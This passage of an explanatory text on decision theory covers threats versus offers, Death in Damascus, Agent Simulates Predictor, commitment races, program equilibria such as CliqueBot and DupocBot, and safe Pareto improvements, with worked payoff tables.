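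Gauthier's later test also treats the two alike. A target who is threatened by mistake loses $10,000 if she refuses, but would have lost only $1,000 if she had never had the policy of refusing, so by that test she should pay. In the Bomb case, using this test cost the agent only $100. Here she loses the policy's protection, because an accurate blackmailer foresees that she will pay whenever he threatens her. The hitchhiker avoids this problem because she has already benefited by the time she has to pay. The refuser benefits only when no threat comes, so when one does come she has no benefit to offset the loss.

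It therefore seems best for an agent to arrange beforehand that she will refuse, through outside binding, Pruss's penalties or the kind of pride that Schwarz describes. Threateners will then usually leave her alone, and she needn't believe that the policy gives her a reason to accept ruin rather than pay a dollar.

### Telling a threat from an offer

An agent who refuses threats shouldn't refuse everyone who proposes a deal. Suppose a seller asks $1,000 for an object worth $2,000 to her, and approaches only people he expects to buy. If his forecasts are perfect, buyers gain $1,000, while people who would refuse never hear from him and gain nothing. The blackmailer and the seller both approach people who will pay $1,000, but she would like to discourage the blackmailer and encourage the seller.

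The usual way to tell them apart is to compare each proposal with a baseline, meaning what would have happened without it:

| | What happens without the proposal | If she agrees | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer | $0 | −$1,000 | −$10,000 |
| Seller | $0 | +$1,000 | $0 |

The blackmailer leaves her worse off than the baseline whether or not she agrees, whereas the seller leaves her better off if she agrees and no worse off if she refuses. Wording alone does not distinguish the two, because the seller could also say, "Pay me $1,000 or you will have to do without this."

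The baseline is often harder to identify. Suppose a man tells a woman he will sell her secret to a newspaper, which would cost her $10,000, unless she pays him $1,000. If he would have said nothing had he expected her to refuse, he is a blackmailer. But he may have already planned to sell the story and only now thought of offering it to her. Accepting his proposal would then save her $9,000, so it looks more like an offer.

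With perfect forecasts, the better policy depends on what he does when he expects a refusal:

| If he expects her to refuse | Refusers lose | Payers lose | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| He stays away | $0 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| He threatens her anyway and carries out the threat | $10,000 | $1,000 | Pay |
| He sells the story as he had planned | $10,000 | $1,000 | Pay |

Paying is better in the last two cases, although most people would call the middle one a threat. An agent who compares policies needs to know how the other party would have behaved if he had predicted a different answer, but she doesn't need to decide whether his proposal counts as a threat. She can't learn how he would have behaved from the wording of the proposal, and he has a reason to mislead her about it.

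The blackmailer can also try to change the baseline before he speaks to his target. In Mechanical Blackmail, the program is already running when the letter arrives. If she takes that moment as her baseline, exposure is the default, and the blackmailer seems to be offering to save her $999,000. To recognise the threat, she has to use a baseline from before he ran the program, when he was still judging whether she would pay. Someone who always took the present situation as her baseline would treat any threat as an offer if the threatener had prepared it thoroughly enough.

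A proposal can be an offer compared with what would otherwise have happened but a threat compared with what should have happened. Suppose a driver asks a stranded hitchhiker for $100 to rescue her. If he would otherwise have driven past, he is making her a valuable offer. If he had a duty to rescue her for free, he is threatening to leave her to die unless she pays. FDT recommends paying whichever way the proposal is described.

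A commenter on Schwarz's post described a case in which this looks like a weakness. Alice agrees to pay Fred $20 for walking her dog, but she usually cheats people out of half their wages. In Schwarz's reconstruction, she works out on Monday that FDT would recommend returning $9 if she later asked for it. This amuses her so much that she pays him the full $20. If she had concluded the opposite, she would have paid him only $10. On Friday she asks for $9 back, though she has no way to make him return it.

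Under CDT, Fred keeps the $20, but under FDT he returns the $9, because he compares the $11 he keeps with the $10 he would have got if FDT recommended refusing. He ends up with $1 more than Alice would otherwise have given him, but she has taken $9 of the wages she owed him.

Fred could instead adopt a policy of never giving up money that is rightfully his. This would cost him $1 if Alice would have cheated him anyway. But it would be a good policy if she cheats people only because they accept such terms, since she would then have no reason to cheat someone she knew would refuse. Fred therefore also has to work out whether Alice cheats because she predicts that people will accept.

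## When the agent can work out the forecast

Fred could only guess what Alice had predicted, but an agent can sometimes work out a forecast exactly, either from her own inclinations or by repeating the predictor's calculation. Knowing the forecast often leaves the agent worse off.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper described the standard case in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death has already forecast whether the man will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and has chosen to wait in that city. The man survives only if he is in the other one.

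Suppose that his life is worth $1,000,000 to him, that the journey to Aleppo costs $1,000, and that Death's forecasts are right 99% of the time. Let p be the man's probability that Death is waiting in Aleppo. Under CDT:

U(stay) = p × $1,000,000

U(go) = (1 − p) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

In Newcomb's problem, CDT gave the same advice whatever the agent believed about the forecast, but here the advice depends on p, and p depends on what the man expects to do. If he is 80% sure that he will go to Aleppo, p is 0.794, so staying is worth $794,000 and going is worth $205,000. He therefore decides to stay. Once he is sure of that, p falls to 0.01, and going is worth $989,000 against $10,000 for staying. Each tentative decision gives him a reason to switch. Death could not announce a correct forecast either, because the man would respond by going to the other city.

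EDT avoids this difficulty. Death is probably wherever the man ends up, so staying is worth $10,000 and going is worth $9,000, and he stays to save the fare. FDT also recommends staying, because the man supposes that if his decision had been different, the forecast would have been different too.

Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, proposed that an agent should perform only acts that she would still think best once she had decided on them. He called such acts ratifiable. For a follower of CDT, neither staying nor going is ratifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT has the advantage of not needing such a test.

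Jeffrey meant the test for EDT, and it changes EDT's answer to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent has decided to take one box and is therefore 90% sure the million is in it. If nothing she does after deciding would be further evidence about the box, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $901,000. One-boxing is then not ratifiable, and she should take both boxes.

This calculation assumes that the predictor detected her decision. An act forecaster must also foresee whether she will depart from it. If it can, then even after she has decided to take one box, reaching for the second would be evidence that the opaque box is empty, so one-boxing passes the test. Jeffrey's rule therefore favours two-boxing against an intention reader but not against a good enough act forecaster.

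### Deliberating until nothing changes

The man in Damascus might do better to change his mind gradually. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains a model of this from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. The agent assigns a probability to each of her possible acts and uses those probabilities to estimate the forecast. She then becomes slightly more inclined towards whichever act looks better. Her new inclination is new evidence about the forecast, so she evaluates the acts again, and she stops when further thought would change nothing. James Joyce argues that she should not choose before then, because a fully rational decision uses all the information she has, including the evidence from her own inclinations.

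If the man follows CDT and deliberates in this way, his probability p of going to Aleppo settles at 0.4995, where each city looks worth $499,500 to him. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius also holds that deliberation should end in a balanced state like this.

Death's task is harder when the man is evenly balanced between the two cities, because his leanings no longer indicate where he will go. Death has to forecast how he will break the tie, which might depend on which city gate is nearer. Anyone who stipulates that Death is right 99% of the time therefore assumes that nothing unpredictable breaks the tie.

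It also exposes a weakness in CDT that Arif Ahmed pointed out with a similar case. Suppose someone offers to sell the man a coin whose toss Death cannot foresee. If he tosses it to choose the city, he survives half the time, and his average result after the fare is $499,500. Without the coin, he has a 1% chance of surviving. Under EDT, he should pay up to $489,500 for it. But under CDT, each city is already worth $499,500 at the balance point, so he has no reason to pay anything. A causalist can say that the man has no idea where Death is, and that neither city is a worse bet than the coin. This is true of each city taken separately, but the man also knows that Death is very probably in the one he is about to choose.

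Some defenders of EDT hoped that deliberation would lead its followers to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that whatever the predictor detected must influence the agent's choice through her beliefs and desires. If she fully knows those beliefs and desires, she learns nothing more about the box from her act, and EDT agrees with CDT.

Skyrms showed that this need not happen if she acquires the self-knowledge gradually. In his model, her act is strong evidence about the box while she is undecided, and the evidence fades to nothing as she becomes certain what she will do. Let x be her probability of taking both boxes. Under EDT, one-boxing looks better as long as it makes the million more than 0.001 more probable than two-boxing does. Suppose that the difference is 0.8 when x is one half and shrinks in proportion to x(1 − x):

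Difference = 3.2 × x(1 − x)

If x starts at one half, it falls until the difference reaches 0.001, at about x = 0.0003, so she ends up 99.97% likely to take one box. Only someone who starts out almost certain that she will take both boxes becomes more certain of it.

Huttegger drops one of the assumptions behind this model and finds plausible forms of deliberation that do lead a follower of EDT to two-boxing. He claims only a partial reconciliation, because the theories can still disagree when someone expects not to be fully effective as an agent. An agent who suspects she will change her mind after deliberating seems to fit that description.

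### Agent Simulates Predictor

An agent with enough computing power doesn't need to consult her leanings. She can run the predictor's calculation herself and find out what is in the opaque box. Whatever she finds, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, so she takes both. A predictor with less computing power can still foresee this, because it can work out what someone who treats the forecast as settled will do without repeating all her calculations. It leaves the opaque box empty, so she does worse than she would have without the extra computing power.

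This problem is called Agent Simulates Predictor. An online post, *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*, credits the problem to Gary Drescher and a formal version to Vladimir Slepnev. The post compares two cases in which the agent and the predictor both reason by searching for mathematical proofs. One reasoner uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The other uses the stronger axioms of set theory, which can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. The agent looks first for a proof that one of her acts would bring $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and performs the first act for which she finds one.

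In the successful case, the agent has the stronger axioms but can check proofs only up to a certain length, while the predictor searches Peano arithmetic without limit. She can prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound, and therefore that it will predict one-boxing if and only if she takes one box. She finds a proof that one-boxing brings $1,000,000 and no proof that either act brings more, so she takes the one box, which the predictor has filled.

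In the other case, the agent and the predictor swap methods. The predictor's search is now limited, so the agent can run it to the end. If the predictor filled the box, she can prove that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000. If it did not, she can prove that taking both brings $1,000, and she finds no proof of anything better. She takes both either way. The predictor can prove this with its stronger axioms, so it leaves the box empty.

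A commenter on the post points out that in the second case the agent's axioms do not even prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so perhaps she is right to treat its forecast as unconnected with her choice. The commenter worries that the agent can prove one-boxing would bring nothing but cannot prove it would bring the million.

For the agent, computing the forecast has much the same effect as seeing into a transparent box. But disregarding observations, as an updateless agent does, doesn't help her, because she learns the contents by thinking. She would have to choose her policy before finishing the calculation, or finish it and ignore the result. If she stops early enough to avoid learning the forecast, she may also miss something she needed to know.

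### Losing at Chicken by predicting

Other people can exploit an agent who computes what they will do and then responds. The political scientist Steven Brams made this point with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is the forecaster's payoff, and the second is her opponent's:

| | Opponent swerves | Opponent goes straight |
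|---|---|---|
| Forecaster swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Forecaster goes straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The forecaster's best response is to go straight if she foresees that her opponent will swerve, and to swerve if she foresees that he will go straight. An opponent who knows this can get 2 by swerving or 4 by going straight. He commits to going straight, and she foresees this, swerves and gets 2. If she could not forecast his choice, he would have to worry about a crash.

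Brams used the numbers only to rank the outcomes. If we treat them as amounts of utility, we can see how accurate she has to be before he can exploit her. Let a be the probability that her forecast is right:

Opponent goes straight = a × 4 + (1 − a) × 1 = 1 + 3a

Opponent swerves = a × 2 + (1 − a) × 3 = 3 − a

Going straight is better for him whenever a is above one half. At 90% accuracy, it gives him an average of 3.7 rather than 2.1, while she averages 1.9. She would do better if he thought she could not forecast, or if she had committed to going straight and he knew it.

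*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game from Soares and Fallenstein with the same structure. A human and an agent who can fully simulate him each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The human can write 9, and the agent, having simulated him, then does best by writing 1. By stipulation she follows updateless decision theory, but she still gets only 1 if she treats the result of the simulation as fixed.

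### When both sides commit

The countess in the previous section could protect herself from blackmail with a policy of refusing, provided that the baron took it into account. The policy fails if he has already bound himself to threaten everyone, including people who are sure to refuse. Her commitment then no longer deters him, and it ensures that she refuses and is exposed, which costs each of them 100. Without the commitment, she would have paid him and lost only 10.

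The outcome depends on who takes whose commitment into account, since neither commitment is stronger in itself. Suppose the baron will stay away if he hears in time that she has committed to refuse, and will otherwise commit to threatening her. She loses 100 if she commits and he doesn't hear in time, and 10 if she makes no commitment, so she should commit only if the chance that he hears in time is above 90%. Similarly, the baron should commit without checking only if she is unlikely to have committed already.

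They could also try to forecast each other. Suppose that each writes a program that can run the other's program before it gives an output:

| The baron's program | The countess's program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run hers, and threaten if it pays | Always refuse | No threat |
| Always threaten | Run his, and pay if it threatens | She pays |
| Always threaten | Always refuse | Exposure |
| Run hers, and threaten if it pays | Run his, and pay if it threatens | Neither program stops |

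In the last row, his program starts hers, which starts another copy of his, and so on forever. Two results would be consistent if the programs could reach them: he threatens and she pays, or he makes no threat and she would have refused. Limiting the number of copies would end the regress, but the innermost copy's default answer would then decide the result. If that copy is hers and refuses by default, he makes no threat, but if it is his and threatens by default, she pays.

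They could avoid the regress by testing each other against simple opponents. Her program checks what his would do to someone who always refuses, and pays only if his would threaten even that person. His program checks what hers would do if he always threatened, and threatens only if hers would pay. Both programs finish running. Hers finds that his leaves committed refusers alone, so it refuses. His finds that hers pays committed threateners, so it threatens. He therefore threatens, she refuses, and the result is exposure. Each program correctly forecast how the other treats a committed opponent, but neither program is itself committed.

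### Commitment races

If whoever commits first gains an advantage, everyone has a reason to commit early. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this problem for agents who consider only the expected consequences of their choices, and not how their options came about. Such agents threaten anyone who is likely to give in. They also give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough, so when two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

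Here, who moves "first" depends on what each agent has learned about the other before choosing, not on clock time. An agent who predicts at noon that her opponent will commit himself at one o'clock, and adapts to this, has in effect moved second.

The race is dangerous because an agent who commits early has had little time to think. Kokotajlo imagines two agents who each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but differ slightly on what counts as bullying. One objects to any demand for more than one's share under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which makes each party's gain proportional to the most it could have got.

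These standards can differ widely. Suppose Ann and Ben divide $100, and Ben has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the money in proportion to the most each could get, which is $100 for Ann and $50 for Ben, so Ann gets $66.67 and Ben gets $33.33. If Ann has bound herself to accept no less than $66.67 and Ben has bound himself to accept no less than $50, they cannot agree, although each asks only for what a respectable theory of fairness allows.

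Kokotajlo argues that even sensible agents may fail to foresee this and choose better commitments, because each gains by committing before it has thought the matter through, even though all would gain if everyone learned more first. People rarely end up in such fights, partly because they care about their reputations and cannot bind themselves at will. Kokotajlo is concerned about artificial agents, which could bind themselves by altering their own code, though he isn't sure the problem is big.

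Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once. An updateless agent does not give in just because she has learned of a commitment, but she must choose her policy from the beliefs she has at some early stage, and she still has to decide how long to think before she fixes that stage.

Brams's payoffs show how this can go wrong. Suppose that an updateless driver thinks there is a probability q that her opponent will adapt to whatever policy she adopts, and otherwise expects him to go straight regardless. She considers two policies. If she always goes straight, she gets 4 from an adaptable opponent and 1 from a stubborn one. If she is adaptable herself, suppose that she gets 3 from an adaptable opponent, because they both swerve, and 2 from a stubborn one:

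Always go straight = 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q

Adapt = 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

Going straight is better when q is above one half. If two updateless drivers both start with q = 0.6, both go straight and crash. Each chose the best policy given her initial beliefs, and she keeps to it even if she learns on the road that the other driver has chosen the same policy, whereas a driver who updated on that news would swerve.

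The April 2025 online post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* claimed that agents could resist the pressure by not simulating each other until they had committed. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but he still thought his solution might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into a disaster.

A softer commitment can limit the damage. Ben, who thinks $50 each is fair, could accept Ann's demand for $66.67 with probability just under 75%. Her demand is then worth slightly less than $50 to her on average, so she gains nothing by making it, and they still agree about three times in four. But Ben has to commit before he knows what Ann will demand, and she has to take his commitment into account.

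### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied games in which players can inspect one another's commitments. Each player submits a program to act for them, and each program receives the source code of the others. In a program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, no player could do better by submitting a different program.

The usual illustration is a prisoner's dilemma in which the players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. In the ordinary game, both defect. In Tennenholtz's solution, each player submits a program that later writers call CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies therefore cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who submits a different program gets at most 1, because CliqueBot defects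 against it.

According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), this solution is very fragile. If two communities write slightly different versions of CliqueBot, the versions defect against each other. Researchers have therefore looked for programs that respond to what the other program does rather than to its source code.

One such program is DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"). It searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Nobody can exploit it if its proof system proves only truths. It is less clear what two copies do, because each seems to need a proof about the other's proof search. Earlier work established that they cooperate if the length limit is high enough, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalization, Transparency,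 and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable can, roughly speaking, prove the statement itself. A proof that both copies cooperate would make both cooperate, so the theorem gives them that proof without an infinite regress.

Cooper and colleagues worry that, in practice, it may be impossible to prove anything about an opponent whose workings are hard to interpret. They build on a program that Caspar Oesterheld devised in 2019, which simulates its opponent without simulating forever. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and does whatever that program does. When two copies meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one simulated copy cooperates immediately, and every copy above it then cooperates too. If ε is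 5%, this takes 19 simulations on average.

Against someone who always defects, the program cooperates only when it does so without looking. The defector gets:

0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15

This is far less than the 3 he would get by submitting the same program. With these payoffs, cooperating is the better reply as long as ε is below two thirds.

The method works less well with three players. A program that simulates both of the others starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, so when ε is small the simulations multiply faster than they end. Simulating only one player, chosen at random, does not always help, because a player's defection may not show whether that player defected first or was punishing someone else.

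Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which fixes how many levels of simulation run. Each simulated program receives a shorter part of the sequence, so all the simulations stop. Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can sustain any achievable set of average payoffs in which every player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on him. Without shared randomness, no simulation-based program can sustain all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's method can.

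All this assumes that players can read each other's programs in full. Duclaux and colleagues instead give each program only a belief about its opponent, expressed as probabilities over the programs it might be facing. The result is the usual program game if the belief is always correct and certain, and the original game if it carries no information. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that emerged when more successful programs gradually became more common.

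An agent can read a program without understanding it, however. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which the programs received each other's source code. Analysing the code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. The organisers of a later tournament provided a ready-made simulation tool.

Program equilibrium does not end the commitment race either. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if the original game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, programs that simply play it are in equilibrium too. In Chicken, "always go straight" against "always swerve" is therefore a program equilibrium, and so is the same pair with the roles reversed. Tennenholtz's theorem also covers mutual swerving and every other achievable result that gives both drivers at least 2. The theorem identifies results the drivers could agree on but gives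 no way to choose among them, and two players who each submit the program for their favourite equilibrium will crash.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A more recent approach, the safe Pareto improvement, can improve the outcome without settling which player's preference prevails. The players replace their game with another that is certain to leave nobody worse off, however they would have played the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. In their version, players delegate to representatives and give them altered goals, which requires everyone to see how the representatives make decisions.

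*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) uses promises that others can check afterwards by observing what happened. The players first commit to act in the real game according to the result of a token game. They then play the token game, for instance by each writing down a word and then revealing it. The words mean nothing in themselves and matter only because of the players' commitment.

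Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add promises of payment and give the following example. In a version of Chicken, the second driver has a third option, to concede:

| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves | Second driver concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driver dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| First driver swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

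The second driver would never concede, because swerving is better for him whatever the first driver does. But conceding produces the largest total, 8, which the drivers can share out by making payments. They agree to play this token game instead:

| | Second driver writes "dare" | Second driver writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| First driver writes "dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| First driver writes "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

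If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second swerves in the real game and the first gives him 3 of her payoff of 8. If both write "dare", they let a random device decide whether they really crash, with probability 5/12, or both swerve, so each gets −2 on average.

Leaving out the option to concede, each payoff v in the original game has become 0.5v + 2.5. This raises every payoff except the winner's, which stays at 5. The drivers' incentives have not changed. Both the original game and the token game have an equilibrium in which each driver dares with probability 1/6. The smaller penalty for crashing does not make daring more attractive, because the other differences between payoffs have also halved. Each driver can therefore accept the token game while still believing that the other will swerve.

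The argument assumes that removing an option that is always worse than another doesn't change how people play, and that people play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and in the scale of each player's payoffs. The drivers also need a way to enforce their promises, and they must agree on the token game before either has committed to daring in the real game regardless of what anyone proposes.

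Payments are not always enough. If the second driver cannot concede, every outcome except a crash has a total of 6, and there is nothing extra to share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the drivers then sell a security to an outsider. They promise that if both write "dare", they will not really crash. They will choose an outcome worth 6 in total and pay the outsider 24, which leaves each of them with −9, as a crash would have done. An outsider who expects each driver to dare with probability 1/6 would pay up to:

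24 × 1/36 = 2/3

The drivers split this money and are better off by 1/3 each whatever happens. For the scheme to be safe, the sale must not influence how they play. They must be unable to make other commitments beforehand, since they could raise the price by making a crash more likely. The outsider must have no further dealings with them, and they should not learn the price until the game is over, because they could infer from it how the outsider expects them to play.

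To see how often such improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. Token games with payments produced improvements more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. The payoffs were random, so the results do not show how often real disputes have a structure that allows such improvements.

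When there are several safe improvements, the players can disagree about which to adopt, and each might commit to accepting only her favourite. In the random games, allowing payments tended to make this disagreement harder to resolve, because players can use payments to shift the gains from one to the other. If they fail to agree, they play the original game, with its risk of a crash.
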